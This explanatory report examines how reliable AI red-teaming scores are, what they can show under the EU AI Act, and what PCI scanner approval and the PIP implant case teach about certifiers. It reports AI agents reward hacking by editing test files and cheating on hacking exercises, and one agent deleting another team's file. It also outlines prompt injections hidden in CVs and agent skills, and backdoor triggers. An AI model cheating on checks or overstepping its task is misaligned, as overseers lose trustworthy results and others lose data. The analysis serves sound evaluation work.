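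Judge error can also make systems with the same failure rate score differently. In one calculation by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss the first system's failures and to raise false alarms about the second. A vendor that states only its judge's overall accuracy has not ruled this out. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each target system and each attack method.

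They do not object to red-teaming without measurement. If the bank's chatbot reveals a real customer's balance even once, that proves it can happen, whatever the success rate.

### How reliable are judge models?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five methods to attack four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. One judge selected the responses it considered harmful, people rated them, and the researchers compared four other judges with the human ratings. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. One of them correctly classified 45% of a Llama model's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

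The title overstates how bad judges are in general. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful, so easy cases, such as flat refusals, were mostly missing. But an attack success rate is calculated from the responses that a judge flags, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The labels also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because people did not review the responses it did not flag.

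False alarms affect some attacks more than others. One method generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Using several judges is a common remedy. *AdversaBench* (2026) points out that users of a product with a single judge cannot tell whether that judge is too lenient or too strict, and uses a panel of three judges, with another model to break ties. A panel reveals disagreement, but the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, so a panel cannot replace human checks.

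Judges do better when the failure is well defined. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. They compared a judge model's verdicts with human review and found the judge highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. For the bank, "revealed an account number" is a much better test criterion than "gave an inappropriate answer".

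### Do repeated runs and different tools agree?

Changing only the evaluator that scores the models' responses can change a product's results. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) had different evaluators score the same responses to the same garak attacks. The evaluators disagreed substantially in 22 of 25 attack categories, and the reported scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction.

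Repeating the attack also changes the result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated attack three times against an undefended model, changing only the random starting point. The runs' average agreement on which requests broke the model was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the grader scored identical responses twice, the agreement was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack. If an attack succeeds before a bank fixes a weakness and fails afterward, it may have failed by chance, so the bank needs several runs before and after the fix.

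Overall scores can be steadier than their components. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 test cases three times and found that the total success rate stayed fairly stable. In 16 of the 30 risk categories, the number of successes was identical each time, but this is weak evidence of stability because the categories averaged only two cases each. With so few cases, a report that ranks a system's weak points by category may reflect random variation.

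Products can also be credited with detecting an attack when they flagged something else. *SkillSecurer* (2026) planted malicious instructions in "skills", files that teach an AI agent a new task, and gave the files to scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent. A scanner might flag a file because of something harmless in it, so the researchers checked whether the evidence it reported concerned the planted instruction. They automated this check, and a manual review agreed with it in 52 of 64 cases. The exact detection rate of these companies' scanners therefore remained uncertain even under controlled conditions, and the researchers reported it as a range.

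*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists what testers should record so that others can interpret a score, including the judge's version and prompt, how the product turns verdicts into a score, which requests it used and how much results varied between complete runs. Where possible, the final score should come from a different judge model than the one that guided the attack, because otherwise the attack may only have learned what that judge flags. The paper also warns that a judge can produce the same overall success rate as human raters while disagreeing with them about individual responses, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

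### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, but it can't study the target and change approach as a real attacker does. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test whether hidden instructions could take over its programming agent, Claude Code, when an automatic safety check was approving the agent's actions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

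Both results can be correct. If all 720 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are similar, and counting them as a single attempt raises the bound to about 4%. Either bound applies only to scenarios like the firm's 72, which did not include Rehberger's attack. His figure is the success rate of an attack he had built to work, not an average over many attacks. Heaton is a technology consultant who advises buyers, and this is a single example, but it shows that a perfect score may provide little assurance against a determined attacker.

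Public contests bring in attackers who adapt. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models in a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. Attackers broke the models in 2.8% of attempts. For the hardest model to break, the rate was 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

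The attempts were clearly not independent and equally likely to succeed. Participants sent an average of almost 1,300 messages each, and at a 2.8% success rate per message, nearly everyone who sent a few hundred would have broken a model. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Either success depended heavily on skill, or a few very active participants sent most of the messages. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the best participants could do to one chatbot.

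### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The most widely reported results concern "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%.

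The results suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios, since a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The method cannot precisely rank models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks below it at 8.0%. A different sample of runs might bring the two much closer together or reverse their order.

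The rates also depend on the tasks. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five had cheated. This is consistent with the tracker, since a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will be caught if someone watches enough of them.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger study in which Dreadnode, another security vendor, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Two earlier audits that used other methods had found 0.3% and 3.4%. Part of the difference may come from what each audit counted, since Dreadnode's figure is a share of passes only. The models passed 41.5% of the time and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so passes that involved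 cheating made up about 15% of all attempts.

Even within Gray Swan's tracker, some rates are not comparable with others. For chemical and biological misuse, the headline score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% and 2.9%. For hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal reports 94.3% over 15 attempts for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is presumably the chance of at least one success in 15, or about 17% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Comparing 94.3% directly with 1.4% would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference.

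Google's newest Gemini models did well on that test of hidden instructions, although they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But PromptArmor claims that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a model that resists one company's attacks can still fail against another's.

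Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more credible for new models, but outsiders cannot judge whether the scenarios are realistic or the verdicts on individual runs were right. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

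Faisal reports that the company pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models it ranks.

The bank could reasonably use the tracker to decide which models to consider for its chatbot, and might drop one that cheated in more than half of the runs. The bank would still have to test the finished chatbot, because Gray Swan has never seen the bank's instructions, its filters or the way the chatbot looks up an account.

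## Can a red-teaming result support a claim of legal compliance?

A red-teaming result can support one part of a compliance claim, usually the part about resistance to attack. It cannot show that a system complies with the AI Act as a whole, because testers cannot check most of the Act's requirements by sending prompts. The Act also sets no pass mark for red-teaming, so even on cybersecurity someone has to argue that the result is good enough.

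The tool that ranks job applicants is a better example than the bank's chatbot, which is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act's testing rules would not apply to it. Suppose the tool uses a language model to read CVs, and some applicants have started to hide instructions such as "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page.

### What the AI Act asks of tests

The main rules on testing are in *Article 9*, *Article 15*, *Annex IV* and *Annex VII* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must therefore choose what to measure and what result it will accept before it sees any results. For example, it might accept the CV tool only if hidden instructions change the shortlist in fewer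 than 1% of cases.

A red-teaming product's default pass mark does not satisfy this rule by itself. The vendor chose that mark for all its customers, but the provider has to explain in its technical documentation why the metrics it used are appropriate for the particular system. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. An attack success rate can be only part of the basis for that judgement.

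Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It treats errors and faults, such as a badly scanned CV, separately from manipulation by outsiders, such as the applicants with the white text. Red-teaming products mostly test for manipulation, and cover only some forms of it. The article also lists poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. A poisoned model may misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase, so a product that never sends that phrase would miss the poisoning.

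The Act does not specify how to measure any of this. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article with machine-learning research and assesses the difficulties of putting it into practice, partly to inform the Commission's work. The European standard on AI cybersecurity was still a draft in July 2026. No vendor can therefore claim that its score is the official measure of cybersecurity under the Act.

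Annex IV requires the provider to describe its test data and metrics, and to include the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A provider that failed a scan three times and passed on the fourth cannot file only the fourth report. Airia's *AI Red Teaming and Compliance*, a vendor's page, advertises a platform that automatically turns red-teaming results into compliance documentation, but a responsible person still has to sign the test reports.

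A signed record of failures can also be used against the company. The law firm CMS warns in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* that a product may count as defective under the EU's Product Liability Directive if its manufacturer knew from red-teaming that it could produce malicious output. Skipping the test also carries legal risk, since CMS adds that ignorance may breach the AI Act where the Act requires red-teaming. Before ordering the test, a provider should decide who will act on the findings.

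A notified body does not have to accept a vendor's report. Under point 4.4 of Annex VII, it can demand more tests or run its own. But the CV tool is assessed through internal control, so the provider alone decides whether the vendor's report is good enough, at least until a market surveillance authority asks to see the file.

### Where a red-teaming report fits

| Requirement | What a report on the CV tool could add | What the provider would still need |
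|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Ways in which applicants could misuse the tool | An analysis of other risks, and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Almost nothing | An examination of the data for gaps and bias |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Whether an attack can bypass an approval step | Evidence that recruiters notice and overrule bad rankings |
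| Accuracy (Article 15) | Very little | A comparison with a sound reference, using representative applicants |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Perhaps some results for malformed files | Tests of ordinary errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Success rates for the attacks in the test | Checks for poisoning, and for weaknesses in the surrounding software |
| Test records (Annex IV) | Logs and a report | Signatures, dates and reasons for the chosen metrics |
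| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Repeat tests after each update | Data from actual use |

Data governance is a large gap in what red-teaming covers. If the model learned from ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men, the tool could resist every hidden instruction and still rank women lower. To find this bias, an evaluator would have to examine the training data or compare the rankings of similar men and women. Software could help with that comparison, but it would be a bias test rather than red-teaming, and the evaluator would have to choose whom to compare.

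Human oversight depends on the people who use the tool. A recruiter with 400 applications and one free hour may accept the first ten names, and an evaluator can only discover this by studying recruiters at work. Repeating an old test is also not enough for monitoring after sale. It shows whether old attacks work again, but under Article 9 the provider must also learn from data gathered in use, such as tricks that applicants have invented since the test.

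Red-teaming is much better suited to one of the Act's prohibitions. According to The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. According to the preamble, the ban extends to systems made for other purposes if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Testers can establish directly whether an output is reproducible. The preamble also mentions red-teaming as a legitimate way to assess compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material, where national law provides a defence for such work.

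If testers can repeatedly produce a banned image with an ordinary request, the provider will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate. Failing to produce one is weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate, because someone else may still find a foreseeable way around them.

### What three vendors claim

Vendors' pages are evidence only of what the vendors say they offer. Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* contains ready-made sets of tests for the Act's categories and recommends one configuration for "complete EU AI Act compliance testing". The employment set has three kinds of probe, for impersonation, disclosure of personal data and excessive reliance on the system's answers. These could be useful for a chatbot that talks to applicants, but none measures whether a CV tool ranks accurately or treats men and women equally.

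The match is even weaker for biometrics. Promptfoo uses the same three privacy probes for high-risk biometric identification and for two practices it lists as prohibited: biometric categorisation by traits such as race, and live remote identification by police. Whether a system falls under those bans depends mainly on its purpose and who uses it, which the system's answers to prompts cannot show. Promptfoo lists duties beyond testing, including human oversight, technical documentation and post-market monitoring, so its own page contradicts the word "complete". That list omits data governance. The page still gives the original timetable for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus has replaced.

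Straiker's *The EU AI Act, Answered* matches the company's products to individual articles of the Act. For Article 15, Straiker offers continuous red-teaming, which is reasonable. For Article 10, on data governance, it offers to inspect an AI agent's prompts and responses for exposed personal data, and clearly states that this does not include "dataset-bias examination", a central part of the article. On another page, Straiker offers a free assessment that will "identify violations and control gaps". A successful attack may be a sign of a violation, but a legal finding also requires facts about the system's purpose, its risk class and the level of security appropriate to it.

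TELUS Digital makes a narrower claim. It says that findings from its product, Fortify 15.1, are ready for audit because the software links each one to security and risk frameworks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common weaknesses; NIST, the US standards agency; and MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI. The company calls the result evidence that a system "was tested against real threats". A report can show that a test took place, but linking a fault to a framework only classifies the fault and does not show that the system meets the framework.

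TELUS Digital also says that the new version has 56,925 attack combinations, up from 6,944, and produces about nine times as many critical findings on the same systems. A customer with two critical findings last month could have 18 this month without changing anything. A clean report from the older version was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. The company says repeat runs now reproduce findings about twice as often, which suggests that many findings from the earlier version did not recur.

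### Applying a laboratory's standard

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, gives a way to check whether a product's results are fit to use as evidence. A laboratory must first validate its method by showing that it works for the intended use. Here, the laboratory could prepare copies of the CV tool with known weaknesses and count how many the product finds. It could also run the product on a copy that ignores hidden text and count the false alarms. A vendor's validation on chatbots would not be enough, because a chatbot and a ranking tool fail in different ways.

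How the laboratory treats measurement uncertainty can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the laboratory prepares 600 different CVs with hidden instructions and compares the shortlist with and without each instruction. The provider's limit is 1%.

| CVs that changed the shortlist | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Is the measured rate below 1%? | Is the upper bound below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
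| 0 | 0% | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.33% | 1.05% | Yes | No |

With two successful attacks, the tool passes if the limit applies to the measured rate and fails if it applies to the upper bound. ISO/IEC 17025 calls this choice a decision rule, and a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must document the rule it used. Article 9 requires a threshold defined in advance, so a provider that picks the rule after seeing the two successes has not met this requirement. As with the bank's chatbot, the bounds cover only attacks of the kind tested.

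Version control is harder for AI products than for most laboratory equipment. The laboratory has to record the versions of the red-teaming product, its attack library, any judge model and the judge's instructions, and the exact configuration of the CV tool. If the vendor hosts the judge model and replaces it overnight, Tuesday's result may come from a different method than Monday's. The laboratory should revalidate the product after such a change, but it can do so only if the vendor announces the change.

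The records must let someone else repeat the test and trace every reported figure back to the original observations, so a dashboard that shows only a percentage would not be enough. For the CV tool, that means keeping each altered CV, both shortlists, the time of the run and the name of the person responsible. If someone overruled an automatic verdict, the original verdict must stay in the file.

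Laboratories can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, but software cannot. A vendor that operates a laboratory could seek accreditation for a specific kind of test, but this would not cover customers who run the same software themselves. A certifier decides whether the laboratory's results, together with the other evidence, show that the law's requirements are met. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a European technical report on AI conformity assessment, describes how ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, could apply to high-risk AI. It also lists measurement and metrics among the technical challenges. A vendor that runs its own tool and then issues a "certificate of compliance" acts as toolmaker, laboratory and certifier.

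### How the payment-card industry approves scanners

The payment-card industry has tested and approved security scanning products for years. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains a security standard for businesses that handle card data. The council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) explains that the standard requires a passing scan of internet-facing systems by an approved scanning vendor at least once every three months. A scan passes if it finds no vulnerability ranked "medium" or "high", and it counts only if the vendor used its approved product.

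The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017) requires a vendor to have at least two employees with relevant experience who have passed an examination. An independent laboratory tests the scanning product before approval and every year afterward. The vendor must control changes to the product and keep its results and working notes for three years. A vendor that no longer meets the requirements typically has 90 days to correct the problem before the Council removes it from the public list, but the Council can also remove it immediately.

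The PCI Security Standards Council and at least one scanning vendor limit what they claim. The Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* says approval means only that a vendor has met the Council's requirements, and is not an endorsement. In a sample certificate from SAINT Corporation (2019), the customer acknowledges that it is responsible for choosing which systems to scan, and that the result covers only the scanning requirement and does not indicate compliance with the rest of the standard. AI vendors could adopt this wording with few changes.

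The scheme has not always worked well. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 planted flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved. The best service found 21 flaws, and the other approved ones found 16 or 17. For each service, the researchers then fixed only the flaws it required them to fix, and had the shop rescanned until the service certified it.

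All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The most thorough left seven detectable flaws in place, and the other approved services left between 15 and 18. None of the six noticed that an attacker could enter database commands through the login form. Some certified the shop even after reporting that its database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure. Two approved services produced the same results, although one cost $495 a year and the other $2,995.

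This was a small study, and the scanners may have improved since. Some misses have an innocent explanation, because a thorough search for database flaws could disrupt a live shop. That does not explain why a service would certify a shop after detecting a flaw that should fail it automatically. A yearly laboratory test can show that a product can find faults, but not that the vendor applies the pass criteria to paying customers. The Council, or an AI regulator with a similar scheme, could check whether vendors apply them by ordering scans under another name, as Rahaman and colleagues did.

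The scheme's laboratory tests with planted faults, approval limited to a named product, change control and narrow certificates would suit AI, but the legal effect of a pass would not carry over. The card standard requires a passing scan, so a pass meets that requirement by definition. The AI Act instead requires appropriate cybersecurity, which no test result establishes by definition.

A harmonised standard could prescribe a particular red-teaming test, but its drafters would first need to agree on which failures matter. Payment scanners can use a common severity scale from 0 to 10, and a shop must fix any flaw that scores 4 or more. AI evaluators lack such a scale, and the severity of a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. The PCI Security Standards Council also warns that a scan is not a penetration test. It compares a scan to trying a doorknob and a penetration test to picking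 the lock. An automated red-teaming product falls between the two because it sends real attacks but often takes them from a fixed list.

### When the tester also sells the fix

Straiker sells both red-teaming and a defence that runs alongside the customer's AI system. NeuralTrust advertises the same combination, saying that every vulnerability its test finds "becomes an enforceable policy in production". Buying both from one firm can save time, since the firm that found a fault already understands it. But the firm also gains if the first test looks alarming and a second test looks excellent after the customer has bought the defence.

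A repeat test can mislead even if no one cheats. Suppose a vendor's test finds that hidden instructions in 40 of 600 CVs change the shortlist. The provider buys a filter from the same vendor, and in a repeat test no hidden instructions change the shortlist. The filter may recognise hidden instructions in general, or it may block only phrases from the vendor's attack library. The provider could find out by having another laboratory write new attacks without seeing that library.

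The payment-card scheme lets a vendor sell both services under certain conditions. If the customer already uses the vendor's security products, the vendor must disclose this in an attachment to the scan report. A vendor that recommends its own product as a fix must also recommend alternatives, and it may not suggest that the card standard requires its products. The AI Act's limits on consultancy by notified bodies are stricter, but they apply to a red-teaming vendor only if a notified body subcontracts work to it. Providers could write the payment-card conditions into their own contracts.

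Ownership can create a similar conflict. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, and the security firms Zscaler and Check Point own two other red-teaming companies, SPLX and Lakera respectively. NeuralTrust competes with all three, so it has a reason to point this out. A provider whose CV tool runs on an OpenAI model can still learn a lot from Promptfoo, but it should disclose the connection if it publishes the result.

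### Two descriptions of one result

Suppose an outside laboratory finds that none of the 600 CVs changed the shortlist. The provider's marketing department might write:

> Independent red-teaming confirms that our recruitment tool complies with the EU AI Act.

The same result would justify this statement:

> On 9 November 2026, a laboratory that we paid tested version 4.2 of our recruitment tool with 600 English-language CVs containing hidden instructions. None changed the shortlist. This met the limit we had set on 2 October for attacks of this kind, a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The result is part of our evidence on cybersecurity under Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The test did not cover accuracy, bias, training data or human oversight, and does not show that the tool complies with the Act.

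An employer that reads the longer statement can check whether it is buying version 4.2 and ask what happens when an applicant hides the instructions in Polish.

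## What does the record of medical device notified bodies show?

Medical device regulation in the EU has gone wrong in two opposite ways. In the 2000s, a notified body kept certifying breast implants while the manufacturer filled many of them with unapproved silicone. The EU then made it much harder to become a notified body, and for years there were too few of them to certify the devices that hospitals needed. The AI Act relies on the same kind of body, so it could have both problems too.

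### The PIP fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in France. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, PIP chose as its notified body the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality management system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007.

PIP's file listed a gel from the American supplier NuSil, but in October 2002 PIP began to use a cheaper one. The EU then moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later. The file still listed the NuSil gel, so TÜV Rheinland approved a product that differed from many of the implants PIP was making.

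TÜV Rheinland examined documents and audited the factory. The commercial court in Toulon later found that the firm had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis and had told PIP's management about each inspection in advance. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. The company also removed its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the fraud at the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation, and the implants could rupture early. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection, and in May 2016 a French court convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

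There is no exact count of the women affected. Press estimates put the number of women who received PIP implants as high as 400,000 worldwide, but only part of the production contained the unapproved gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* refers to tens of thousands of victims. In one set of proceedings, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

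### The missing gel

In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 of the implants and bought none of the approved gel. It had hidden its purchases of the other gel but had not falsified the NuSil figures, so anyone who compared those figures with the number of implants made could have seen the problem. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things an auditor verifies. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the suspicion.

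TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was difficult because PIP bought seven other silicone gels from NuSil, made several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. The auditors worked by sampling, which is normal in a management-system audit. TÜV Rheinland also said that reported ruptures of PIP's implants had stayed close to 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers. These points could explain why auditors missed a modest shortfall in one year's orders, but not how they could overlook a year without any purchases of the main ingredient.

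According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment from the same day, PIP also repeatedly departed from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints. The auditors recorded these problems but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certification.

Most of those auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland France, a subcontractor in the same group as the notified body. TÜV Rheinland France had done business with PIP since 1997 and also managed PIP's commercial relationship with the notified body, including the notified body's fee.

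### What a notified body owes to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. Until then, German courts had rejected every such claim, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive then in force required of a notified body.

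In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the purpose of the body's work is to protect the people who end up with the device. Whether they can claim damages from a body that fails to meet its obligations depends on national law, which may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

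The ruling gives notified bodies an incentive not to look at business records, since a body that never does may never find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The French courts could draw on a criminal investigation that showed which records the auditors had seen.

### The French judgments

French judges disagreed for a decade about whether the TÜV companies were liable. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), the Toulon court held both companies liable in 2013. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that they then had to pay about 1,700 women €3,400 each in provisional compensation, or €5.8 million in total. When an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the women faced having to repay the money.

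| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in later proceedings | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 |
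| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the findings of fault, but quashed parts of both 2021 rulings |

The Versailles appeal court also ruled in January 2021, and TÜV Rheinland's lawyer cited that decision to support the company's case, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled the question of fault in both cases. It agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that warranted an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. It also held the subcontractor responsible for its own lack of vigilance.

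The remaining dispute was about when liability began. The Aix court had awarded damages for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had set the start date at September 2006, although its own findings about the gel supported an earlier one. The Cour de cassation sent the damages in the Aix case, and one distributor's claim in the Paris case, to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable. It is therefore settled in France that the certifier can be liable, but the Lyon court had to work out much of the compensation.

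Two other points in the May 2023 rulings could matter to future certifiers. Women outside the EU can claim, because people there trust the CE marking too and a suspension would have stopped the exports. Women can also claim for anxiety even if their implants never ruptured. In the Paris case, many received a provisional €3,000 for anxiety and another €3,000 because the fraud violated their right to respect for their health.

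The prospect of paying these sums gives a certifier a reason to be careful, but payment can come many years after an inspection. Thirteen years passed between the inspection of PIP's factory and the final ruling on fault.

### How the EU tightened the rules

The failure went beyond one certifier. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) also mentions safety problems with some metal hip joints and surgical meshes. It attributes these problems partly to weak oversight of notified bodies and to imprecise rules on how national authorities should approve and monitor them. Patients were therefore better protected in some countries than in others.

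In 2013 the Commission introduced clearer binding rules on approving and monitoring notified bodies, and recommended unannounced audits. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made these changes permanent. The most far-reaching change is the joint assessment, already required under the 2013 rules. When a body applies for designation, the national authority must examine it together with a team that normally consists of one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. They visit the applicant, review its procedures and staff, and list the deficiencies it must correct. The outside experts therefore see the same evidence as the national authority, which still makes the decision.

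Several of the new rules correspond closely to what went wrong at PIP. The AI Act contains few of them.

| Failure in the PIP case | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier announced its audits | Unannounced audit at least every five years, with tests on a sample of devices | Periodic audits, with no explicit duty to make any of them unannounced |
| No one compared gel purchases with production | For class III devices, a check of materials against finished devices where appropriate | No equivalent, though the body may retest a system during an audit |
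| Auditors grew close to the client | As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row | General duties of independence and impartiality |
| National authorities applied different standards to certifiers | Joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other countries | National authority assesses the applicant; other countries and the Commission may object |

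The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the PIP scandal broke and fewer than 60 by 2018. Some weak bodies probably left because they could not pass a joint assessment. Others may have merged or decided the work was no longer profitable, so the decline does not measure how much patients benefited.

Notified bodies and authorities still apply the legal requirements differently, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Commission's latest reform proposal. Joint assessments may have raised the minimum standard without making the bodies consistent. A better test of the reforms would compare how often certified devices turned out to be dangerous before and after them, but the rules for classifying devices and reporting incidents changed during the same years.

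### The shortage of notified bodies

Under the Medical Devices Regulation, every existing notified body had to qualify again. Authorities could accept applications from 26 November 2017, and the first designation came about 14 months later, in January 2019. When the regulation began to apply, only about a quarter as many bodies had qualified as were working under the old rules when the PIP scandal broke.

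| Date | Bodies designated under the Medical Devices Regulation |
|---|---|
| November 2017, when applications opened | 0 |
| January 2019 | 1 |
| May 2021, when the regulation began to apply | About 20 |
| January 2023 | 36 |
| December 2025 | 51 |

The last figure comes from the Commission's proposal of December 2025, in the version the Council of the European Union published. Another 19 designations cover in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, which have their own regulation. Many organisations hold both designations, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

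Manufacturers also had to get their existing devices reassessed. In January 2023 the Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation by October 2022, and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

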